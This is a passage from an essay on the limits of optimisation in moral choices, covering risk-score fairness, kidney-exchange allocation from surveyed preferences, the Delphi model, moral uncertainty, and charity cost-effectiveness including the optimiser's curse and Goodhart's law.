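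A risk score's precision is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Its miss rate is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk. Northpointe's standard requires equal precision in both groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. ProPublica's requires equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates, which she calls error rate balance.

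Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 600 | 600 |
| Will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Will reoffend, labelled high-risk | 210 | 126 |
| Won't reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| Won't reoffend, labelled high-risk | 140 | 84 |
| False-positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

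In group A, the score catches 70% of the 300 reoffenders, which is 210 people. If they make up 60% of everyone with the label, another 140 people must have it by mistake. Those 140 come from the 300 who won't reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 46.7%. In group B there are fewer reoffenders to catch, so fewer mistakes come with them, and more harmless people among whom to spread the mistakes. If p is the share of a group that will reoffend, known as the base rate, the general rule is

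false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If a risk score has the same precision and miss rate for two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates, then its false-positive rates must differ, unless the score is perfect or identifies no reoffenders. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 20% at the same precision would mean missing 70% of its reoffenders instead of 30%. Keeping the miss rate at 30% would require a precision of about 78% in group A, and a high-risk label would then indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group.

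A judge who ignores the score faces the same constraint, because her own decisions about whom to treat as dangerous also have a precision, a miss rate and a false-positive rate, linked by the same equation. Usually, though, nobody calculates them. The base rates in the equation may also be inaccurate, because they count only people whom the police caught. If officers watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing rather than behaviour.

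The choice between the standards depends on what the label is for. A judge who reads "high risk" needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, which favours Northpointe's standard. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble can complain that his chance of going to jail depends on his group, which favours ProPublica's. His complaint is much weaker if the label leads to something that helps him. Chouldechova mentions a score that federal officials use to reduce the risk posed by people under supervision, who can benefit from a high-risk label instead of being penalised for it. Using risk scores to offer people help getting to court, for example, would make false positives much less harmful, and I expect the dispute over them would matter less.

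### What prediction leaves out

Some of judges' apparent errors may be moral judgements. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges began to see risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers expected did not appear.

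Young people reoffend more often, so a formula that minimises crime will count youth against a defendant. Many people also think the young are less to blame, which counts in favour of a shorter sentence. This resembles Dancy's claim that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, but here youth counts both ways in the same case. A formula could include both if somebody decided how many extra crimes to accept for each year taken off a young person's sentence. The Virginia judges made that trade-off case by case, without stating the rate they used, so nobody can check whether they treated two nineteen-year-olds alike.

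Others think risk should not decide at all who is jailed before trial. Julia Dressel, a computer scientist known for her research on COMPAS, told Yale Scientific that nobody should lose their liberty on those grounds before a fair trial. In optimisation terms, she treats liberty as a constraint, so a better forecast gives no reason to relax it. New York took a step in this direction in January 2020, when a new law required judges to release without bail most people charged with non-violent offences, whatever their risk. For those defendants, the law made both the program's forecast and the judge's reading of the case largely irrelevant. Legislators have since amended it several times, partly to restore some of judges' discretion.

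## Kidney allocation: learning the objective from people who disagree

New York law specified which risk bail judges should consider. When two patients could use the same kidney, somebody has to decide what should count, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with themselves. Defenders of calculation can meet Samuel's demand for a clear and confident objective by building one from ordinary people's choices, or by weighting several moral theories by their confidence in each and optimising the average.

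### How kidney exchange works

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a patient often has a husband or sister who is willing to give her one. But their blood types may be incompatible. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, while a patient with type AB can take one from a donor of any type. In a kidney exchange, incompatible pairs trade donors. Suppose Anna has type A blood and her husband has type B, while Boris has type B and his sister has type A. Boris's sister can give a kidney to Anna, and Anna's husband can give one to Boris.

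Loops of three or four pairs also work, but surgeons have to do all the operations at once, because otherwise a donor whose patient had already received a kidney could back out. A stranger who gives a kidney without asking for one in return can start a longer chain. The exchange has to choose a set of loops and chains in which nobody gives more than one kidney. Once it allows loops of three, no known method is guaranteed to find the largest number of transplants quickly in a big pool, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use optimisation software.

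Counting transplants doesn't always determine who should get a kidney. Suppose Carl, who has type B blood, joins with his wife, who has type A. Anna's husband can give his kidney to Boris or to Carl, and two people get transplants either way. The program will pick one of the men because of some detail in how it searches. If Boris is 30 and Carl is 70, many people would think their ages should matter.

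### From survey answers to weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to break such ties using the public's moral judgements. They asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Eighty named age as something to consider, but the instructions had given age as an example. Fifty-three named behaviour that affects health, 44 named general health, and 18 named dependents. The team kept the top three attributes and gave each two values, producing eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in every possible pair.

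To turn the choices into weights, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams. It gives each kind of patient a score p, so that

probability that a person chooses i over j = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

and finds the scores that best fit the answers.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
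| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that a person choosing between the top two kinds of patient will pick the healthy one with probability 1/1.236, or about 81%. The scores reflect how widely people agree, and people can agree about a small difference, so this doesn't mean that the healthy patient's life counts for four times as much. If every respondent thought that one patient should come narrowly ahead of another, nobody would choose the second, and fitting the model would push the two scores as far apart as possible.

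Freedman and colleagues recognised this, and they had never asked anyone to choose between two patients of one kind and three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then finds the matching with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the program found kidneys for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. Every kind of patient was about equally likely to get a kidney without the scores, but when the program used them, the top-scoring kind got kidneys nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring kind. Almost all of the change was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

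The team then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the program matched almost the same patients. The exchange could therefore be unsure of its weights, because it needed only a ranking. But a ranking isn't always enough. Suppose the program must choose between saving one patient each of the top and bottom kinds and saving one each of the second and third kinds. With the original scores, the first pair has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.339. With the nearly equal scores, the second pair does, 1.997 to 1.993. Such choices seem to have mattered little in the simulations.

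Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would have to consult patients, donors and doctors. But a better sample would help only if the people surveyed already have settled views.

### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people 60 kidney allocation questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

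In one of the six repeated questions, the first patient would gain ten years of life from the transplant, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Among the 52 people in the larger of two studies, answers split 53% to 47%. On average, a person gave their own more frequent answer to this question 86% of the time. That average was 86% to 88% for the three questions that divided people, and at least 99% for the three on which almost everyone agreed. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

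That understates how often two surveys would disagree. Someone who picks one patient on eight days out of ten counts as 80% stable. But her ten answers form 45 pairs, and in 16 of those pairs the two answers differ. A researcher who asked her on two of those days would therefore get different answers more than a third of the time.

The team estimated each person's weights from all her answers and used them to score both patients in a question. The gap between the scores was the best predictor of whether she would go against her usual choice, which was more likely when the scores were nearly equal. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since one question with five differences was among those with stable answers.

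A defender can find this partly reassuring. The woman dividing her four hours faced the same problem when her weights were nearly equal, and she thought little depended on how she divided them. If a person thinks two patients have about the same claim to a kidney, neither choice is a serious mistake. But the person's answers alone can't show whether they consider the claims equal or can't compare them, and a system that learns from one afternoon's answers will apply that afternoon's choice to everybody.

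The effect on a fitted model can be large. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and used it to predict that person's choice between every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of the pairs, only slightly more than the 73% or so for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few answers. When the team invented a respondent who followed one rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

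### What people say when they explain

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, choose between two patients at a time, and explain their decisions.

Half of the participants used a rule that simple weights can't express. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others, having heard that people live five to ten years on dialysis, ignored waiting time until it approached five years. Many models assume that each additional child or year of waiting counts the same. If such a model learns that a patient with one child should get one point more than a patient with none, it must give a patient with three children two points more than a patient with one. Those two points may outweigh a long wait, even though the person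 the model is meant to represent sees no relevant difference between having one child and having three.

A programmer can fix that by letting the model use thresholds. People who give the same weight for different reasons are harder to deal with. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because he might not look after the new kidney, while others thought he was partly to blame for needing one. They would agree about a man who still can't control his drinking, but might disagree about one who has been sober for ten years, because the worry about the new kidney has mostly gone and the blame hasn't. Similarly, one participant thought obesity should count less if it came from a genetic or other medical condition, but the patients' profiles didn't show whether it did. This is close to Samuel's point about context, and to Dancy's claim that the same feature can count differently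 from one case to the next.

Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed an opinion during the interview. Researchers analysing a survey would average out such changes as noise, but a person who changes her mind after thinking about a case may be learning something. If so, her last answer deserves more weight than her first. Researchers can't tell from her answers alone whether the change was noise or learning, so they have to ask her why she changed her mind. This is hard to do on a large scale, because few people can explain themselves at length about thousands of cases.

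This suggests a weaker version of Samuel's premise that is easier to defend. People can start without a clear objective and reach a fairly clear one, partly by working through cases. A method that records and optimises their first reactions leaves out that stage. Thirteen of the 20 thought artificial intelligence could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight.

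### Delphi

Freedman and her colleagues worked with three attributes chosen in advance. A language model can take any description, so it needs no fixed list. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly from American crowd workers. Users typed in an act and got back a short verdict, which could take account of some context. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. People whom the researchers asked to check answers in new cases approved of about 92% of Delphi's, compared with 52% for GPT-3, the best-known general language model of the time, used without examples.

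The public soon found cases where Delphi failed. The New York Times reported that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked it whether he should kill one person to save 100 others. The answer was yes, but it changed to no when he raised the number to 101. Other users found that they could get approval for terrible acts by adding that the acts would make everyone happy. Few people who had a reason for Austerweil's first answer would give the second, which suggests that the system had learned which phrases tend to go with approval more than what makes an act right.

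Its makers had warned that it was an experiment, not a source of advice. In a 2025 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, they described it as a system for predicting the judgements of Americans and reported that it was biased and knew little about other cultures. They suggested combining what a system learns from cases with explicit rules. They traced their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed working out moral principles from people's judgements. But Rawls meant the considered judgements of competent, impartial people, and it is not obvious that quick verdicts from crowd workers qualify.

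General chatbots have since become much more persuasive on moral questions. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues, Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice by the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. But chatbots' answers still depended on how a question was worded. Also in 2025, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model may advise against an act when asked whether to do it, but in favour of the same act when asked whether to refrain. People in the study showed no such tendency. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but good advice on one phrasing of a question is weak evidence that a model has a stable objective.

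### Optimising without a settled theory

A person who can't decide between moral theories can still calculate. In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that she treat doubt about ethics much like doubt about the weather. She gives each theory a credence, her degree of confidence in it, and the credences add up to 1. An act's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strongly that theory favours it. Where the theories' scores are comparable, she should choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of its scores weighted by her credences.

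Take the familiar case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless she turns it on to a side track, where it will kill one. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that counts lives, under which turning the trolley scores +4. Her other 0.4 is in a theory that forbids killing, under which turning it scores −10. Doing nothing scores zero under both. The expected choiceworthiness of turning it is

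0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6

so she should leave it alone. Now halve every score in the second theory. It still forbids killing and still ranks every act as it did before, but turning the trolley scores −5 and the total is 2.4 − 2 = +0.4. She should turn it. Her credences are the same, and so is everything that either theory tells her to do. The answer depends on how many saved lives equal one broken prohibition, and neither theory contains that exchange rate.

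For theories that share no scale, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores are equally spread out. With only two options, the gap between them is then the same size in both theories, so the theory with more credence always wins and she would turn the trolley.

A third option can change the result. Suppose she could also send the trolley into a crowd, killing 25 people instead of the five. That scores −20 on the theory that counts lives, and −10 on the other if it treats all killing as equally forbidden. The new option widens the spread of the first theory's scores, so the gap of 4 shrinks when she divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Turning the trolley on to the side track now comes to about −0.6, and doing nothing wins. An option that both theories rank last or joint last has reversed her choice between the other two. She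 could avoid this by measuring the spread over every conceivable act, if she knew how each theory would score them all.

### When both theories agree and the sum does not

Confidence in a theory may also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a supply of insulin that many diabetics may need or an unconscious patient in another room. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, and the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to forecast that well. For each act, Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in any theory whose verdict depends on calculations the robot can't do reliably, then rescale the credences to add up to 1.

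In one of their examples, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which applies a rule where there is one and calculates consequences where there isn't. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule that covers the insulin.

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
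|---|---|---|
| Score under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score under the two-level theory | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in the two-level theory | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, yet the right room wins because of the adjustment for context. With the original credences, the left room would have won by 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit a larger share of women than men in every department but a smaller share overall, because more women apply to the departments that are hardest to get into. They think the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and don't regard it as a fault.

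Szabo and Modgil are right that agreement can count for little. Both theories rank the insulin higher because of the same unreliable forecast, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. But the reversal also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. If act utilitarianism scored the rooms 4 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, the gap between them would be the same, but the left room would win by 4 to 3. It seems safer to correct the forecast itself. If the blockade may well end next week, the insulin is worth less under both theories, and they may then favour the patient without anybody overruling them. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people should adjust their credences the way the formulas do.

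### Who decides how to count

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) object that adding up people's opinions doesn't avoid the moral choice, because somebody still has to decide whose opinions count, how to collect them, and how to combine them. In the kidney study, the researchers decided to ask online workers, leave out dependents, and describe a patient's age as either 30 or 70, and each of these decisions affects who gets a kidney.

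The method of combining opinions can decide the outcome even when nobody disputes what the opinions are. Suppose nine committee members rank three patients. Four put Ann first, Bob second and Cat third. Three put Cat first, then Bob, then Ann. Two put Bob first, then Cat, then Ann. If the patient with the most first places wins, Ann gets the kidney because she has four. But five of the nine prefer Bob to Ann and six prefer Bob to Cat, so Bob would win a vote against either of them. The committee can't determine from the rankings alone which method is fairer.

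This is a good objection to the claim that a survey makes the objective neutral, but a weaker one to using a survey only to improve on current practice. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees in real exchanges often set the weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. A published survey at least lets other people see the choice and argue with it.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020) go further in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, arguing against relying on any single score where people are concerned. People differ in their values, and their notions of fairness generally can't all be satisfied at once, as the dispute over risk scores showed. Instead of looking for the best outcome, Kloumann and Tygert would rather imitate the law, which mostly forbids things and reacts when something goes wrong. They admit that a single score may be enough for a simple problem, such as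 steering a robot vacuum cleaner.

Kloumann and Tygert take one of their examples from statistics. Suppose we have to estimate three unrelated averages, say the weight of a trout, the price of a house and the length of a film, from measurements with the same margin of error. The obvious method is to estimate each from its own data. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that a method that uses all the data for each estimate has a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Kloumann and Tygert think it bizarre that irrelevant data can help, and blame the habit of adding separate errors together. The mathematics is sound if only the total matters. But the total can fall while one of the three estimates gets worse, and if the three were patients, the one with the worse estimate would have a reason to object.

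Their advice suits part of the kidney problem. An exchange can forbid the use of race, and it can refuse to give up a transplant in order to favour a patient people prefer. But under those rules Boris and Carl can both still be eligible for the same kidney. The rules don't determine which of them should get it, and a program with no criterion for deciding will still pick one.

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Conitzer explains that a program often can't list the acceptable matchings and leave the choice to a committee, because there are too many. If a pool contains 30 separate ties like the one between Boris and Carl, there are 2³⁰ matchings, or more than a billion. The program has to shorten the list before anyone can read it, and it can't do that sensibly without some measure of which matchings are better.

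That is one of seven reasons he gives for automating some moral decisions. He also argues that a self-driving car has no time to consult anyone, that a website makes too many small choices for people to review, and that people decide badly when tired, drunk or personally involved. A program may also predict a drug's effects better than the program's designers can, or cost less than staff. He doesn't claim that these reasons outweigh the risks, which vary from case to case. For example, a doctor can check a proposed kidney match before anybody operates, but nobody can check a car's decision to swerve before it acts.

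His remaining reason is that a program can follow a policy that people have settled in advance. Auditors can test it on invented patients, and nobody can bribe it. Much of that advantage disappears if officials can overrule the program whenever they like, but if they can never overrule it, its mistakes stand. Conitzer suggests allowing an override only when a large majority of human judges agrees. This gives people who want final decisions left to human judgement a rule for when to use it, without requiring them to list the exceptions beforehand. The bail judges who did worse than the score were overruling it alone, so requiring several people to agree might prevent some bad overrides, though it would probably block some good ones too.

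## Charity: the most good per dollar or the person on the street

Unlike a kidney exchange, which has to give each kidney to somebody, a charitable donor can give to whomever she likes or keep her money. She may therefore wonder whether she needs to rank her options at all. Samuel took up this question in her Vox advice column in September 2024, in response to a reader who tried to make every donation do as much good as possible but felt bad about walking past homeless people without giving.

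Samuel answered that helping people takes many forms, which have no common measure. The reader would need one to find the best way to help. Even "the neediest" has no single meaning, because poverty is only one kind of need. She thought people had applied optimisation too widely, and that donors should divide their giving.

Richard Yetter Chappell replied later that year, in an online post and in his comments under it. His reply predates Samuel's essay of January 2025, so it addresses where to send money and not her broader claim about how to be a good person. Chappell defends effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and put money and work into them. He wrote that because some trade-offs are hard, people will sometimes struggle to tell which option is best, but that this doesn't entitle a donor to ignore large and obvious differences.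 He also rejected the claim that a homeless man and a distant child with malaria are too different to compare, since both need help and the donor happens to be able to see one of them.

Chappell also wants people to use judgement informed by numbers. He thinks critics wrongly assume that numbers must either settle everything or count for nothing. A sensible person shown a calculation in favour of murdering a rival will conclude that it contains a mistake, even if she can't find it, as she would with a proof that 1 = 0. Samuel could accept most of that, but they disagree about whether it matters morally that the donor is standing in front of the man.

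### The guide dog and the eye operation

To illustrate a large difference, Chappell compares a charity that spends $50,000 training a guide dog with one that could restore the sight of someone with trachoma for $50. Trachoma is an infection that can turn the eyelids inwards in its late stage, so that the lashes scrape the eye. Effective altruists have used such comparisons since the movement's early days. *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023) quotes a version from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income.

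The price of the dog is about right, but the rest of the comparison is wrong. Blindness from trachoma is irreversible, as *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) points out, so surgery can only prevent it. The philosopher Peter Singer talked of curing it in a 2013 lecture, but conceded in a comment that he should have said "preventing". Preventing a case of blindness also costs more than one operation, because many patients would never have gone blind and the condition often comes back. If it comes back in half of patients and only 5% would have gone blind without surgery, surgeons must operate on 40 people to prevent one case, which costs $800 to $2,400 at $20 to $60 an operation. On those assumptions GiveWell (2009), an American organisation that assesses charities, put the cost at well over $1,000.

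An infectious-disease doctor who commented on the fact check thought $100 was a fair figure, since people who need the operation already have advanced disease. She disclosed that she is married to Toby Ord, the philosopher from whom Singer took the comparison. Singer suggested using cataract surgery instead as the example of restoring sight. In 2017, GiveWell very roughly estimated that this surgery costs $1,000 per severe visual impairment reversed, though it later put that research on hold. At that price, the $50,000 needed to train one guide dog would restore the sight of about 50 people. Chappell's ratio of a thousand to one is therefore about twenty times too high, but his argument still holds, because hardly anyone would choose to provide one guide dog over restoring the sight of 50 people.

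### The case for giving where it does most

If a dollar does fifty times as much good at one charity as at another, giving $1,000 to the weaker charity does as much good as giving $20 to the stronger one. Few donors would cut their gift by 98% without thinking about it, yet many choose a charity without checking how much good it does, even though the stronger one would cost them no more. Similarly, someone may reasonably refuse to run into a burning building, but if she goes in and can carry out two children as easily as one, she has no excuse for leaving the second.

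The case also rests on impartial concern, the view that a person's suffering matters equally whoever and wherever she is. Singer argued in 1972 that somebody who would ruin his clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should give up as much to save a child abroad, because distance makes no difference to what the child loses. A donor needn't be a utilitarian to accept this. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), Chappell argues only that helping others effectively should be one of a person's main projects, alongside her other duties and within the limits of other people's rights. He wouldn't generally criticise anyone for supporting an excellent cause that isn't the best.

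This reasoning counts against dividing a gift. If each dollar does 5 units of good at charity A and 1 unit at charity B, a donor with $1,000 does the most good by giving all of it to A. Investors spread their money to protect themselves from a bad year, but the people a charity helps gain nothing when its donors also give elsewhere. A very large funder, such as GiveWell, which expects its 2026 grants to approach $1 billion, has a better reason to spread its money because it uses up the best opportunities.

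Samuel's premise doesn't support dividing a gift either. If two kinds of help can't be compared, a donor may split her money between them or send it all to one, so Samuel needs another reason to favour splitting it.

Another complaint is that optimisers abandon people who are expensive to help. In 2016 Mark Goldring, then head of Oxfam GB, said his charity shouldn't work only in countries such as Bangladesh, where schooling is cheaper, because that would abandon the children of South Sudan. Chappell replies that a charity with a limited budget abandons somebody whatever it does. If it educates 100 children in South Sudan when it could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh, it leaves 900 more without schooling. This answers the charge of abandonment, but Goldring was also worried about the people who most need help. Someone who shares that worry could give each South Sudanese child extra weight,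 and would then have to decide whether one of them counts for more than ten children in Bangladesh.

Some donors may not be trying to do what the rankings measure. Effective altruists say they welcome people of every moral view. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, the philosopher Lim argues that if they do, they can't assume a donor has made a mistake when she pays $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, about twice what they estimate it costs to save a life. She may hold other values. This argument is more convincing for the wish than for the guide dog, because a donor who cares about blind people presumably also cares about people with cataracts.

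Robeyns (2025), in *Some thoughts on charitable donations*, describes giving to investigative journalism and human-rights groups, whose impact she thinks nobody can quantify. Chappell argues that if donors like her have evidence suggesting that such groups do more good than malaria nets, an optimiser should fund them too, and that otherwise these donors have no grounds for thinking them the better choice. He is right that the aim of doing the most good doesn't exclude politics. But without figures, an optimiser has to rely on judgement, as Robeyns does, and calling the result an expected value doesn't make it more reliable.

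### Comparing a life with a doubled income

Ranking charities requires a common scale. Health economists use the QALY, which Amia Srinivasan, in the London Review of Books' *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, called "a universal currency for misery". GiveWell uses its own unit, the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year. It measures other outcomes in the same unit and calls these values moral weights (GiveWell, 2025). Preventing the death of a five-year-old counts as 134 units. A year of complete disability counts as a loss of 2.3 units, and a year with clubfoot, a deformity present from birth, is about 0.237 times as bad. Correcting clubfoot therefore gains about 0.55 units a year, or 30 over some 55 years.

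GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives very rough estimates of what $10,000 can do. Multiplying them by the weights gives each programme a score.

| What $10,000 does | Weight for each person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year | 1 | 15 |
| Corrects clubfoot in 8 children | 30 | 240 |
| Prevents 2 young children from dying of malaria | 127 | 254 |

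The malaria and clubfoot programmes almost tie. If the malaria programme prevented 1.8 deaths for the money instead of 2, the clubfoot programme would rank higher. Cash ranks far below both, and a donor would prefer it to the malaria programme only if they valued a child's life at less than 7.5 doubled incomes. The estimate for cash leaves out its effects on health and on neighbours, but the gap is wide. Samuel's doubts about ranking seem reasonable for the malaria and clubfoot programmes, while Chappell's point about large differences applies to the comparison between cash and malaria.

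On the same scale, the man on the street is expensive to help. If he lives on $10,000 a year, doubling his consumption for a year costs $10,000, which would do the same for about 15 of the people GiveWell has in mind. The scale leaves out whether anybody stops to talk to him, and it treats every doubling as equally good, whatever a person starts with, which amounts to setting η at 1 in the climate economists' formula.

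At first, GiveWell's staff based the weights on their own values, and in early 2019 a child's life counted as 48 units and an adult's as 85. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued lives more highly relative to income than the staff did, and valued children's lives well above adults'. GiveWell raised both figures to 100, then adjusted them by age using a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. The weights now rise from 84 for a newborn to 134 for children aged five to nine, and fall to 12 for people over 80. GiveWell calculated the figure of 2.3 for a year of disability by dividing the value of a life at each age from ten upwards by the years the person has left, then averaging the results. This is close to the figures governments use, which GiveWell (2017) found often value a year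 of healthy life at two to three times a year of doubled income.

Asking the people a charity helps seems fairer than asking its staff, but their answers can't always be placed on a numerical scale. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on new surveys in 2025. About a quarter of respondents in Kenya said that no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to choose a cash programme over one that saved one more child. Suppose a researcher asks four people how many cash recipients would outweigh one child's life, and they answer 50, 100, 150 and "no number". If she takes the last answer literally, the average is infinite, and she would never choose the cash programme however many people it reached. If she drops it, the average is 100, but she has ignored the person with the strongest view. She could use the median, 125, but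 she couldn't justify that choice from the answers alone.

GiveWell's researchers call their approach unsatisfactory and "ad hoc". In GiveWell's 2026 podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld says questions about moral weights have no "clear true answers". GiveWell has therefore begun funding some programmes by the standard of a donor who values income gains twice as much as GiveWell does. It planned to spend up to $10 million on them in the first year.

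New evidence has changed the figures more than that. About two years before the podcast, GiveWell's researchers concluded that one large cash programme was about three times as cost-effective as they had thought. Studies had found that fewer infants died in households that received $1,000, and that the recipients' spending helped people nearby. GiveWell still rates the programme below its other uses for the money. So a donor who disagrees with GiveWell's ranking may do better to question its facts than its weights.

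### The optimiser's curse

The thousandfold difference between guide dogs and eye operations shrank when people checked it. As with Markowitz's portfolios, the option at the top of a list is often one that somebody has overestimated. Suppose a donor compares ten charities, each of which really does 10 units of good for $100. Her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. The largest of ten such errors is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations. The charity she picks will therefore look worth about

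10 + 1.54 × 5 = 17.7

although it is worth 10. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It arises even though none of her estimates is biased on its own.

She can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for charities of that kind:

adjusted estimate = m + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average of the true values, s is their standard deviation, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in her estimates. The formula assumes that the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve. In the example all the charities are equally good, so s is 0 and every estimate shrinks to 10. If the true values had a standard deviation of 5, the fraction would be one half, and an estimate of 17.7 would shrink to about 13.9.

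Shrinking lowers the winner's score, but it can change the order only when some errors are larger than others. Suppose m is 10 and s is 5. One charity has an estimate of 30 based on a single weak study, with an error of 20, and another has an estimate of 20 with an error of 5. The first shrinks to 11.2 and the second to 15, so she should choose the second. People make a similar adjustment when they trust a restaurant with hundreds of good reviews over one with a single perfect score. Holden Karnofsky, who founded GiveWell with Hassenfeld, argued for such adjustments on its blog in 2011.

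GiveWell also adjusts trial results downward for more specific reasons. Trials of vitamin A supplements found that they cut deaths among young children by 19% on average, but GiveWell expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today. Coefficient Giving, another large funder, calculated in 2022 that its own method rated the same grants 18% more cost-effective than GiveWell's did, partly because GiveWell makes such adjustments.

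Nobody can observe m or s directly, so the correction depends on a judgement about how much charities really differ. Someone who thinks they hardly differ will shrink every estimate almost to the average, which leaves little reason to compare charities. The costs of American life-saving programmes vary enormously, which suggests that the true differences are large, though part of that variation must be error.

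### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse arises even if charities never learn how donors judge them. If they do, they can change their behaviour to suit the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials rely on it for control. People now state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

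A charity can do less good by lowering its overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes on administration and fundraising. Donors have long judged charities by this ratio, which is easy to find in the accounts, and a charity that spends most of its money on overheads probably is wasteful. But suppose a charity with $1 million spends $100,000 on overheads, half of it on staff who check that mosquito nets reach the right families. It buys 180,000 nets at $5 each, and 90% of them, or 162,000, arrive. If it sacks the checkers, it can buy 190,000 nets, but only 80%, or 152,000, arrive. Its overhead ratio falls from 10% to 5%, and 10,000 fewer nets reach families. In 2013 the heads of three American organisations that provide information on charities, including Charity Navigator, published an open letter asking donors to stop relying on the ratio.

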